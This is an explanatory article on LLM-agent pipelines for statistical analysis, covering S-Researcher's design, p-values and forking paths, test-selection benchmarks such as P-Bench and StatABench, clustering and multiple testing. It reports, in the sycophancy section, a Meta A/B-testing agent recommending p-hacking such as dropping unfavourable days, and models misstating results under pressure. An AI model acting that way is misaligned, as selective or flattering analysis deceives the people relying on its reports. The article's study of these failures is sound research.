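# Automated data analysis by multiple LLM agents: unreliable test selection, confirmation bias and safeguards

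## How a multi-agent analysis pipeline works

A large language model (LLM) can do much of a data analyst's work, such as writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to run next. A model that works in such a loop is called an agent. Several agents with separate jobs can form an analysis pipeline, which turns raw data into a finished report with figures. Statistical tests protect against chance findings only under certain conditions, and a pipeline can break those conditions without the report showing it. For example, a reader who sees one result cannot tell whether the agents ran one analysis or two hundred.

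*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 systems for automated data analysis. Some use a single model for everything, while others have a planner that assigns tasks to separate workers, such as one that explores the data, one that builds models and one that writes. More than 90% had no explicit mechanism for trust and safety. That category includes privacy and fairness as well as auditing, so the figure is not a count of systems without statistical safeguards, but it gives some idea of where developers have put their effort.

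### From raw data to report

S-Researcher, a social science platform from Renmin University of China, is a useful example because its developers describe the agents one by one. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) presents the design. S-Researcher succeeds a simpler "AI social researcher" attached to the social simulator described in *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

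The data normally come from that simulator. A user enters a research question, S-Researcher designs an experiment, and LLM agents play the participants. In one case study, they played 5,525 pupils in 221 classrooms. Users can also run only the analysis and reporting parts on their own data. They can change the agents' work at any stage.

Before any data exist, a configuration agent specifies the treatment and control groups, the number of repeat runs, the statistical tests and the confidence levels. This looks much like an analysis plan fixed in advance, except that another agent chooses statistical methods again once the results are in. Wang and colleagues describe no rule requiring the second choice to match the first.

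When the simulation ends, a data-processing agent pools the runs, extracts the metrics at each step and writes a summary of the data in words. A planner agent reads that summary, sorts the variables by type, and plans which questions to ask, what kind of analysis to use for each, and which metrics to look at. The planner therefore decides what to analyse after seeing a summary of the results.

Three agents then carry out the plan. The visualization agent writes code to plot each item and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. The statistical agent chooses methods from a registry of over 40 tools, based on the research question and the characteristics of the data. The registry includes parametric, non-parametric, time-series, Bayesian and multi-factor methods. Parametric tests, such as the t-test for comparing two averages, make assumptions about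 how the data are distributed, while non-parametric tests assume less. Finally, a review agent repeatedly checks the figures and statistics and sends back comments "until the findings are coherent and well-supported".

Wang and colleagues give no limit on the number of rounds, and they do not explain what the reviewer counts as support. If the reviewer is more likely to judge a significant result as supported than an insignificant one, this stopping rule will tend to end the loop at significant results.

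The writing stage is similar, with an outline agent that plans the report and a writing agent that fills in one section at a time. The writing agent's instructions vary with the kind of study. For a study that looks for the mechanism behind an observation, they tell it to emphasise causal mechanisms and dose–response relationships, which the data may not contain. A second review agent scores the draft from 0 to 5 on technical rigour, clarity, validation and writing quality, and the system rewrites weak sections until every score reaches the threshold. The simulator's online documentation, RUC-GSAI's *Report Generation*, lists an optional report reviewer that checks a draft for logic, clarity, fluency and completeness. A well-written report based on the wrong test could still meet most of these criteria.

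### What the developers tested

To evaluate the reports, Wang and colleagues asked three outside experts for each of three case studies to score 12 aspects of the work from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.89 for a simulation of how culture spreads between neighbours, 3.82 for a public goods game (in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot) and 3.47 for the classroom study. The developers attributed the lowest score mainly to weak analysis and writing, because the agents had to interpret a comparison of several competing hypotheses that differed only slightly.

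The experts liked the reports' logical flow and choice of analytical methods. They complained most often that the reports made little use of the existing literature, had shallow theory and lacked robustness checks, which rerun an analysis under other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds. The lack of robustness checks matters most here because they would expose a finding that depends on one lucky choice.

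Nine experts' opinions of three case studies are limited evidence, and they don't measure how often the reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues do not measure how often the statistical agent picked the right test, and they describe no correction for running many tests. They did measure the effect of removing other parts of the system. Without the automatic check-and-repair step for simulation code, for instance, code quality fell by 22.4%. They give no such figure for the agent that reviews the statistics.

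They also checked some conclusions outside the simulator. In the public goods game, 120 human participants responded much as the simulated players had, with a correlation of 0.915 across the six experimental conditions. This is decent evidence about the simulated players, at least on average, but it provides little evidence about the agents that analysed them, since almost any sensible test would detect a strong and simple pattern.

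### P-values, forks and specifications

A small example is enough to explain the statistics. A school draws lots to give four of its eight pupils a reading app, then tests all eight at the end of term. The four with the app get the four highest scores.

The null hypothesis is that the app makes no difference, so each pupil would have scored the same with or without it. If so, only the lots decided which scores ended up in which group. The lots could have divided the scores in 70 equally likely ways. One of these puts the top four scores in the app group, and another puts them all in the other group, which is just as lopsided. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this extreme, which is 2/70, or about 0.029.

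By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is at or below 0.05. This threshold is meant to limit false positives, which are results declared significant when there is no effect. A school that tried many useless apps and ran only this test each time would wrongly declare success at most 5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the app is useless. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn against that reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's position on the subject. They also warn against treating a conclusion as true because its p-value is at or below 0.05.

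Suppose one of the four pupils with the app missed half the term. The analyst could defend either keeping or excluding that pupil, so the choice is a fork. Excluding the pupil leaves seven scores and 35 ways to choose by lot which three pupils get the app, so the p-value becomes 2/35, or 0.057. The remaining app pupils still hold the top three places, but the result is no longer significant.

At another fork, the analyst might count only the splits that favour the app, reasoning that nobody expects a reading app to make pupils read worse. This halves the p-value to 0.029, making the result significant again. A specification is a complete set of choices, one at each fork. The two forks here give four specifications, with p-values of 0.029, 0.057, 0.014 and 0.029. Ten forks with two branches each would give 1,024.

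A test's 5% false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the analyst fixed the specification before seeing the data. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write the test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the analyst's choices. If the analyst tries many versions of φ and reports the best, the test becomes T(y; φ_best(y)) and the guarantee no longer holds. This is what people usually mean by fishing or p-hacking.

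Their main interest is the less obvious case T(y; φ(y)), in which the analyst runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. For example, an analyst might look at the scores first and leave out the absent pupil only if that pupil did badly. The analyst can truthfully say they ran a single analysis, but that doesn't make the p-value valid, because a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, and with other data the analysis would have changed too.

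Gelman and Loken describe a study of men's arm circumference and their attitudes to redistributing wealth. The effect the researchers were looking for was not significant among American subjects when they used the full questionnaire from their Danish study. Two of the questions were unreliable in the United States, and the effect became significant without them. Dropping unreliable questions is reasonable, but the data prompted the decision, so readers can't take the p-value at face value. The same problem arises whenever the planner in S-Researcher picks its metrics after reading a summary of the results.

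### Confirmation bias, sycophancy and p-hacking

Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, interpreting or reporting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, can affect which branch of a fork an analyst takes. Suppose the school's analyst is convinced that the app works. They look for absent pupils and mistyped scores after a disappointing result, but not after a pleasing one. Each check may be legitimate on its own, but checking only the disappointing results skews the analysis towards that belief.

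Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. For example, a head teacher who mentions having paid for the app gets a more favourable report than one who does not. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, without assuming anything about intent. Its taxonomy includes open agreement and flattery, as well as quieter forms such as selective evidence and the omission of alternatives. The quieter forms are more worrying in data analysis, because a user who never hears of the other specifications cannot object to their omission.

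Deliberate p-hacking is running specifications until one gives the desired p-value, then reporting that specification because of its p-value. An analyst may do this just to get a publishable result, without believing in the app or having a user to please. FORRT's *Garden of forking paths*, a glossary entry on research methods, distinguishes p-hacking from other practices by intent, and notes that practices without any intent to corrupt a result can have the same effect.

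The concept of intent is hard to apply to a model, but an experimenter can hold the data fixed and change one thing at a time, either the belief stated in the agent's instructions or the hopes the user expresses. For p-hacking, the session log shows how many specifications the agent ran and which ones it reported.

Meta has an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing the readings from unfavourable days. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because experimenters want positive results.

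### Where error gets in

Arithmetic is the easiest part of a pipeline to secure. In Meta's system, the model chooses the procedures and their order, but ordinary code computes every number, and the system issues a formal report only if each table and figure traces back to that code's output. This is a good defence against invented numbers, but it does not establish whether the procedure was right or whether the user should have asked for it. A pipeline with flawless arithmetic can still go wrong in the choice of test, repetition, selection or the written conclusion.

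A program can correctly compute a test that is wrong for the data. If the school had handed out the app by classroom instead of pupil by pupil, the 70 arrangements would not have been equally likely, and the figure of 0.029 would have been meaningless. In S-Researcher, this risk lies with the statistical agent and its registry. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents make subtle errors of inference even on well-defined testing tasks. These errors tend to go unnoticed because the code runs and returns a plausible number. Daley and colleagues describe a related failure in their own agent, which loads written instructions for each kind of task as it needs them. A malformed command produces a visible error, but nothing signals the omission when the agent never loads the relevant instructions.

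Any pipeline with a review loop is set up to analyse the same data repeatedly, since each set of comments can prompt another specification. The time this took a human analyst used to limit it somewhat, but an agent can run another comparison in seconds. In the zero-effect experiments of *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), models that searched through ten rounds of analysis produced false positives 9.6–12.5% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

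Repeating an analysis would do much less harm if the reader saw every run. In S-Researcher, the planner selects the metrics and the review agent helps decide which version of an analysis stands, but Wang and colleagues do not mention whether the report includes the abandoned versions. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose all their analyses and all the p-values they computed, because selective reporting leaves the published p-values "essentially uninterpretable". The pressure to select can also come from the user. One of Meta's experimenters told the agent that a result would be significant without a certain date and asked it to look for valid reasons to remove that date.

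The written conclusion can misstate the result even when the right test is run once and reported in full. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, studied the writing step alone by giving a model fixed summaries of results and collecting 480 reports under different instructions. With neutral instructions, none of the 30 reports on a clear effect got the facts wrong. With instructions to be brutally critical, 29 of 30 got them wrong by casting doubt on the real effect. Those instructions asked only for weaknesses, so the errors partly reflect the model following instructions.

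When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 reports written under instructions to look for positive signals misstated the facts. Surprisingly, most of them presented the study as solid evidence of no effect. But when the summary showed that a different variable explained the apparent effect, none of 120 reports misstated the facts under any of the instructions. Another LLM graded the reports, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

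Wording can become stronger than the evidence supports even when nobody applies pressure. In the classroom study, Wang and colleagues compared each hypothesis with real survey data on which pupils get their teacher's attention. The winning hypothesis had a correlation of 0.152 with the real rankings, which they describe as "significantly exceeding" the runner-up's 0.122, but they report no test of the difference. If the two correlations came from independent samples of 5,525 pupils, the p-value would be about 0.11. Because they come from the same pupils, the correct test requires a different calculation, which could give a higher or lower p-value.

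Their account of the public goods game is similarly inconsistent. Simulated players contributed a little more when their leader had been forced to contribute than when the leader had chosen to. Wang and colleagues call this effect statistically significant in one place and "near-zero" in another. Both descriptions can be correct, since with enough data even a tiny effect gets a small p-value. But readers who see only one description will come away with a different finding depending on which one they see.

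## How agents choose statistical tests and how often they err

Most statistical software will run a test on any columns of the right type, even if the test doesn't suit them, so choosing a test takes judgement. It helps to narrow the options in a particular order. An agent can do some parts of this job from the data file alone, but others need information that the file may not contain.

### How to choose a test

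The analyst starts with the estimand, which is the exact quantity the analysis should estimate. Defining it settles some of the later choices about the analysis. "Does the reading app work?" is too vague to test, because it could mean the effect of giving pupils the app or the effect on pupils who actually use it. Suppose one pupil missed half the term. An analyst who wants the effect of giving out the app should keep that pupil, because some pupils will be absent in any school that tries it. The effect of using the app is harder to estimate, since pupils who turn up may differ from those who don't.

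The analyst next considers the type of outcome. For a reading score, the analyst can compare averages. For a pass or fail result, the analyst can compare proportions, for example with Fisher's exact test. If the outcome is how many weeks a pupil takes to finish a first book, some pupils will still be reading when term ends, and the school will know only that they took longer than that. Survival methods such as Cox regression can use these incomplete times, whereas averaging only the pupils who finished would make the average time too short.

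The analyst then works out which observations belong together. Suppose every pupil gains about two points over the term, and pupils' scores range from 40 to 90. A paired test, which uses each pupil's own gain, will easily detect the improvement. A test that treats the "before" and "after" scores as two unrelated groups will probably miss it, because two points is tiny compared with the differences between pupils. Pupils in the same class also belong together because they share a teacher, and statisticians call such a group a cluster. An agent can easily lack the information for this step, since the file may have a column for the class but not record whether the school drew lots by pupil or by class.

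The shape of the data matters only after that. A t-test compares averages, and in a small sample one extreme score can dominate an average. If that score is a typing error, the analyst should correct it. If it is real, a rank-based test limits its influence by replacing each value with its place in the order. But rank-based tests such as the Mann–Whitney test don't compare averages, so switching to one can also change the estimand.

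By this point only a few tests are left, and the analyst should pick one before seeing any p-values.

### What a registry settles

With a registry like the one S-Researcher's statistical agent uses, an agent calls code that somebody has already checked. This helps because agents that write freely in R, a programming language many statisticians use, may invent functions, set parameters wrongly, or fall back on Python when R has a more suitable method (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *DARE*).

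However, code that runs without error can still use the wrong population, unit or time range, as *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) points out for programs that fetch European statistics. The paper separates valid syntax and successful execution from statistical validity. A registry mostly helps with syntax and execution.

A registry of statistical tests could check sample size, data type and whether a column is roughly bell-shaped, and refuse to run a test if the data fail. It can't check in the same way whether observations are independent, because that depends on how the data were collected. If the registry is short, an agent may settle for the nearest listed method when the one it needs is missing.

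### Early measurements

*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced StatQA, a set of 11,623 questions about real tables. The model gets a description of each column, including its data type and whether it is normally distributed (bell-shaped). It must name the relevant columns and every method that applies. On a sample of 1,163 questions, GPT-4o got 44.2% right with no help and 64.8% when the prompt included a worked example and the conditions each method requires.

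In most of the errors, the models recognised the type of task, such as comparing variances, but chose a method whose conditions the data didn't meet. They did this even when the prompt included those conditions. Three postgraduate statistics students, who could consult the same kind of reference material, scored 53.4%, though three students are too few to say much about statisticians in general. The human participants more often mistook one type of task for another.

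StatQA marks an incomplete list of methods as wrong, so GPT-4o's score of 64.8% probably understates how often it could have named at least one usable test. But the model never had to look at the data, because the column descriptions already gave it some of the information needed to choose a test.

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a pipeline with a registry, because it gives models a toolkit of 35 statistical functions to call. It has 404 questions on 18 topics, and GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 68.6%. For 198 of the questions, the model has to analyse a dataset with the toolkit, and every model did worse on these than on the more conceptual questions.

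The developers examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right. They classed 74% of these failures as statistical, such as misreading a p-value or running an outlier detector when the question called for a test of variances. The rest were engineering errors, such as a parameter of the wrong type. The setup around the model also had a large effect. On the dataset questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 53.5% in the basic setup and 85.4% in CrewAI, a framework for coordinating agents. Gaps in the model's statistical knowledge therefore can't explain all of its failures in the basic setup.

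The benchmark is harder than a random sample of statistics questions, so the 68.6% success rate does not apply to everyday questions. To guard against memorised answers, the developers rewrote questions that two models had answered correctly. They kept the rewritten questions that at least one of the models failed, plus some that experts had judged to be good.

### P-Bench

P-Bench, the benchmark that *Fisher-R1* introduced in 2026, comes closest to the statistical agent's job. Its 425 tasks come from published papers in economics and biology and from teaching materials in medical statistics. They cover 17 categories of method, and no category makes up more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by always running the same test. The agent gets a research question, a dataset and a description of the study. It then chooses a method, writes and runs R code, and reports a p-value and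 whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

In one task, the agent must determine whether therapy by telephone reduced depression among elderly people living alone in Tamil Nadu three weeks after the therapy ended. The file has 3,009 observations from only 1,113 people, and the agent has to notice for itself that the researchers interviewed the same people up to three times. The reference analysis uses a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for repeated measurements, and gets a p-value of 0.876.

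The developers got each reference answer by rerunning the original analysis or rebuilding it from the paper's methods section, and experts then audited every task. They labelled 203 tasks easy and 222 hard. A task counts as hard if its method needs careful specification, as Cox regression does, or if the developers deliberately damaged the data, for example with outliers.

P-Bench has two scoring rules. The Raw rule asks only whether the agent reached the same decision as the reference analysis. The Strict rule also requires a similar p-value, and it measures similarity on a different scale, because equal gaps between p-values can mean very different things. The gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is trivial, while the gap between 0.1 and 0.0000000001 separates weak evidence from overwhelming evidence. The rule therefore converts each p-value into a z-score,

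z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and smaller p-values become larger z-scores. The agent's z-score must be within 0.5 of the reference. If the reference p-value is 0.03, for example, the agent passes with anything from about 0.008 to 0.05.

GPT-5.4 reached the right decision on 92.9% of easy tasks and 58.3% of hard ones. The hard-task result is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible decisions. Under the Strict rule, GPT-5.4 passed 64.7% of easy tasks and 30.5% of hard ones. On the hard tasks, nearly half of its correct decisions came with a p-value far from the reference.

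Running the agent again is of limited help. The developers gave each model three attempts at every task, and all three of GPT-5.4's attempts failed the Strict rule on 60.8% of the hard tasks. When only one attempt passed, a user without the answer key would not know which to believe.

In one cancer research task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, meaning the share of cells in the sample that are cancerous. It identified a few tumours with extreme values but still ran a linear regression, and it reported a highly significant association that these outliers had produced. The reference analysis found no significant association. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the values, so a tumour with a hundred times as many mutations as the next one ranks just one place higher.

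The agent in this example had the relevant fact but did not use it. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) reports similar failures. Its error categories include one for wrong tests and misread p-values, and another for cases where the agent ignored its own correct reasoning or output in its final answer. A log that mentions outliers is therefore poor evidence that the analysis dealt with them.

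Models newer than GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, may well do better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave models three multiple-choice statistics exams. Overall scores ranged from 54.8% (Gemini 2.0) to 78.1% (Grok 4.3), and newer versions generally beat older ones from the same family. But exam questions don't include messy datasets. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) gave data to newer agents, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulated search for drug targets. Its audit of their code recorded which kinds of analysis each agent ran but didn't judge whether those analyses were valid.

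### Better documentation and better training

One possible remedy for poor test selection is to show agents the documentation for suitable methods. Sun and colleagues' system, DARE, does this with a library of 8,191 R functions. Each entry describes the data that the function needs, such as their distribution and number of dimensions. DARE compares the user's request with these entries and gives the agent the three best matches.

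The search works much better when the request describes the data. In one comparison that left the profiles out of the library, the search ranked the right function first for 77% of requests, but this fell to 55% when Sun and colleagues deleted the details about the data from the requests. For example, "cluster the samples in my sparse, high-dimensional gene data" points to far fewer methods than "cluster the samples".

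On the team's own benchmark of 100 R tasks, DARE raised the average score of ten models from 31.8% to 62.2%. All ten improved, and the best, Grok-4.5, reached 72%. The gains were much smaller on P-Bench, where *Fisher-R1* added DARE to two older models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B. The 14B model gained about five points on each measure, while the 7B model improved on hard tasks and got slightly worse on easy ones.

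| Agent | Easy, right decision | Easy, p-value also close | Hard, right decision | Hard, p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Same model with DARE | 56.7% | 32.3% | 39.2% | 18.5% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
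| Same model with DARE | 84.1% | 46.6% | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the contrast, but their tasks also differ. Sun and colleagues built theirs from example scripts in the same library that DARE searches, so the library usually contains the right function. At least one of their tasks also asks for a particular procedure, whereas P-Bench never names the method. Documentation seems to help agents find and run a function more than it helps them choose an analysis that suits the data.

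Even on Sun and colleagues' own benchmark, 378 of 1,000 runs with DARE ended in a wrong answer. In one task, all ten LLMs received the right documentation but reported results from a model configured differently from the one the user had requested.

Training the same two Qwen models helped more. Fisher-R1 used simulated datasets, for which the reference p-value could be computed by running the intended method. The models first learned to imitate worked solutions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the data and checked assumptions before choosing a method. They then practised on their own, with 90% of the reward based on how close their p-value was to the reference and 10% on the decision.

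Imitation alone raised the 7B model's Strict score on hard tasks only from 13.2% to 14.3%, and lowered it on easy ones. Practice alone raised the hard score to 25.2%, and combining the two raised it to 30.6%. A model can apparently learn to perform the steps of checking assumptions without getting better at choosing a test. Training the models on StatQA-style questions also gave small and uneven gains, so learning to pick methods in a quiz doesn't transfer well to real data.

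The trained 7B model roughly matches GPT-5.4 under the Strict rule, but much of its improvement came from completing more analyses. The developers examined one run of each 7B model on all 425 tasks. Operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method fell from 50 to 29. Statistical judgement also improved, since the share of runs with the wrong method fell from about 21% to 7% when operational failures are excluded.

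The trained model still failed the Strict rule on 213 tasks. In 78 of these, it specified the statistical model or the study design wrongly, including the 29 wrong methods. In another 65, it mishandled damaged data. The developers found no case where the only problem was a miscalculated p-value. The trained model remained seriously weak on tasks with damaged data, where its Strict score was 23.1%, compared with 57.2% on clean ones.

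### When more than one test is defensible

All these scores compare the agent with a reference analysis, but a good statistician might have chosen a different analysis, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. For example, another P-Bench task is about deaths among seriously ill hospital patients. The request gives the number of patients in the reference analysis, 5,732 of 9,105 after filtering and handling of missing data, but doesn't specify the filter. An agent could reasonably end up with a different set of patients.

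In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), coding agents tried to reproduce a published social science study. The researchers traced most of the persistent mismatches they inspected to gaps in the documentation. For example, the original paper did not explain how to treat people who gave no answer about their income. Agents handled such gaps in different, defensible ways, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

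P-Bench accepts that several methods may be defensible for the same task, so neither its scores nor its training rewards depend on the name of the method. The paper argues that an unsuitable method will typically give a p-value some way from the reference, so comparing p-values catches it indirectly. The reference analyses come from peer-reviewed papers or authoritative teaching materials, and experts checked them. Under a looser version of the Strict rule, which allows a gap of 1.0 between z-scores, GPT-5.4's scores rose to 72.6% on easy tasks and 38.4% on hard ones, so it still got most of the hard tasks wrong.

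This answer works only where the defensible methods roughly agree. In the school example, keeping the absent pupil gave a p-value of 0.029 and excluding the pupil gave 0.057. The z-scores are only about 0.3 apart, but the results fall on opposite sides of 0.05, so an agent that chose the other branch would fail under both rules.

One of Fisher-R1's training tasks has a similar problem. It compares the response times of two groups of servers. The Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.018, while Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives 0.071. The answer key lists Mann–Whitney as correct and Welch's test as naive. That is fair for this task, which is to determine whether the distributions differ. But Welch's test would be a reasonable choice for a company that pays for total computing time, because it would care about the average.

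The Strict rule also penalises differences that have no practical effect. By the developers' definition, an agent that reports a p-value of 10⁻¹³ fails if the reference is 10⁻¹⁰, although both values would lead to the same decision. For these reasons, GPT-5.4's Strict failure rate of about 70% on hard tasks probably includes a fair number of sound analyses. The wrong decisions are harder to excuse, particularly in cases like the tumour data, where the agent had already seen the problem.

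### The cost of ignoring clusters

Some choices are wrong. A common error is to treat clustered observations as independent, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the school's district gives the app to whole classes of 20 pupils, chosen at random, and then compares the pupils' scores. Pupils in the same class tend to have similar scores. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between classes. Suppose it is 0.05, so 95% of the variation is between pupils within the same class.

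The survey statistician Kish's design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. It is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation and n is the number of observations per cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this formula to AI evaluation. For 1,000 pupils in 50 classes of 20, with ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95. The variance of the estimated effect is therefore nearly twice what an ordinary test assumes, and the 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 513 unrelated pupils.

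The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is the square root of the variance, so it is √1.95, or about 1.40, times as large as the test assumes. A result counts as significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 assumed standard errors from zero, which is only 1.96/1.40 = 1.40 true standard errors. If the app does nothing, chance alone will take the estimate that far about 16% of the time, more than three times the nominal error rate of 5%.

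Larger clusters raise the false-positive rate much further. With 100 pupils per cluster and a correlation of 0.30, the same calculation gives a rate of about 72%. In simulations with clusters of 100, Ntani, Inskip and colleagues (2021, *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*) found that a correlation as low as 0.01 can be enough to give misleading results.

They also found that ignoring clusters doesn't always produce false positives. If the district had drawn lots within each class, both groups would contain pupils from every class, and the differences between classes would largely cancel out. An ordinary test would then tend to find significant differences too rarely, so the agent needs to know how the district drew the lots.

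*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) tested whether code quality predicted the token cost of a review, using three language models that reviewed the same software changes. In the pilot data, the p-value was 0.044 when the researchers treated every review as independent, 0.19 when they grouped reviews by code change, and 0.25 when they grouped them by software project.

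The usual remedies for clustering are a mixed-effects model or a cluster-robust standard error, which estimates the uncertainty from the variation between clusters. Both have conditions, so an agent that spots the clustering and picks the standard correction can still get the wrong error rate. *GYROval* warns that cluster-robust methods tend to understate the uncertainty with fewer than about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test produces false positives 8–12% of the time.

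Simulated people, such as the participants in S-Researcher's experiments, raise the same problem. Agents in the same run of a simulation respond to one another, so each run is a cluster. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put eight copies of the same model in each run, gave each copy a private briefing, and let them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Afterwards, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed more than those of copies that received the same briefings but had no discussion.

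That result shows that interaction changes the agents, but it doesn't by itself show that agents in the same run become alike. The intra-cluster correlation is more direct evidence, and it was mixed, ranging from −0.079 to 0.129 across the four main combinations of scenario and condition, with no more than eight runs in each. At the top of that range, the design effect is 1.91, which gives a false-positive rate of about 16%, similar to the school example. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each run as a single observation, however many agents it contains.

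This advice matters more as simulations grow. With 1,000 agents in each run, a correlation of 0.01 between agents in the same run gives a design effect of about 11, and a test that treats the agents as independent will produce false positives about 55% of the time.

Repeated answers from one model cause a similar problem even when agents don't interact. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) generated 28,800 simulated psychiatric patients, 30 for each combination of model, demographic group and condition. Treating them as 28,800 independent patients would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small.

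An agent that receives data from a single simulation run can't estimate how much the result would vary in another, whichever test it picks from the registry. Running the simulation more times can fix this, unlike adding more agents or answers. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulations for relying on a single run, and repeats its own simulation of an online forum 30 times with different random seeds.

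## How trying many analyses produces false findings

Even an agent that always picks a suitable test will report false findings if it runs many tests and reports only the best result. The 5% error rate applies to each test separately, so the chance that at least one gives a false positive is higher and depends on how many tests the agent runs and how much they overlap.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the school's reading app does nothing, and the school tests ten outcomes that have nothing to do with one another. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and so a 95% chance of avoiding one. If the tests are independent, the chance that all m tests avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

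1 − (1 − 0.05)^m.

If no real effects exist and the tests are independent, each with a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 87% for 40. A school that runs 40 such tests will get two false positives on average, so if it reports only significant results, it will usually have something to report.

The formula doesn't hold when the tests are related. If the school ran the same test on the same data 40 times, it would always get the same answer, and the error rate would stay at 5%. Most real searches fall between repeating one test and running independent ones.

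### Why some searches do more damage

Suppose an agent compares the reading scores of the two groups in 40 ways, using averages, ranks, trimmed averages and so on. Every test uses the same pupils and scores. If the lots happened to put the better readers in the app group, most of the tests will show a difference; otherwise most won't. The results are highly correlated, so each extra test adds little to the chance of a false positive.

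In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated 12 ways of searching through data that contained no real effect. In one simulation, they ran seven tests of the same comparison, including a t-test, a rank-based test and several tests that trim extreme values. At least one was significant about 7.5% of the time. Seven independent tests would have given 30%, so running these seven was equivalent to running about one and a half independent tests. The simulated data were normally distributed, and they expect a larger increase in false positives with other data.

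Testing new outcomes raises the false-positive rate much more. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the rate was about 40%, as the formula predicts, and it was lower when the outcomes were correlated.

Testing subgroups also raises the risk of a false finding, because each subgroup contains different people. Splitting the sample once, for example into boys and girls, and testing the whole sample and both halves gave a false-positive rate just over 10%. The halves share no pupils, so their tests are independent and would give a rate of 9.75% by themselves. Testing the whole sample adds little because it only combines the two halves.

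Excluding a few outliers can change a result even when most of the data stay the same, because a few extreme values can decide it. When Stefan and Schönbrodt tried 12 methods of detecting outliers, each with at least three tests, the false-positive rate rose to almost 30%. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* simulated reaction times, which often include some very slow responses. Choosing the best of three outlier methods doubled the false-positive rate, and choosing the best of six tripled it.

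This helps to explain why agents in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* did not produce more false positives. Over ten rounds, they changed which background information the analysis adjusted for, but the treatment, outcome and units stayed the same. Across all eleven models, the false-positive rate was 11.1%, about what two independent tests would give and far below the 40% expected from ten. The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, already had a rate of 7.5%, so trying more analyses accounts for only a little over half of the excess above 5%. An agent that could also change the outcome or pick subgroups would probably produce many more false positives.

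Trying several analyses can also help researchers find real effects. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that each extra attempt at removing outliers is another chance to detect one. Whether this benefit outweighs the extra false positives depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If they run one test of each, with a 5% false-positive rate and a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, they get 45 false findings and 50 true ones, so 47% of their findings are false. If they instead try several analyses of each hypothesis, and this triples the false-positive rate to 15%, they get 135 false findings. Even if they also detect all 100 real effects, 57% of their findings are false.

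### Four common liberties

The best-known demonstration of this problem predates LLM agents. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with 20 people per group and no real effect. They allowed the analyst four kinds of flexibility that were common in psychology and counted how often at least one test was significant at the 0.05 level.

Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, independently reran the simulations and got nearly the same figures. They also counted the tests that each liberty involves, so the results can be compared with the formula for independent tests.

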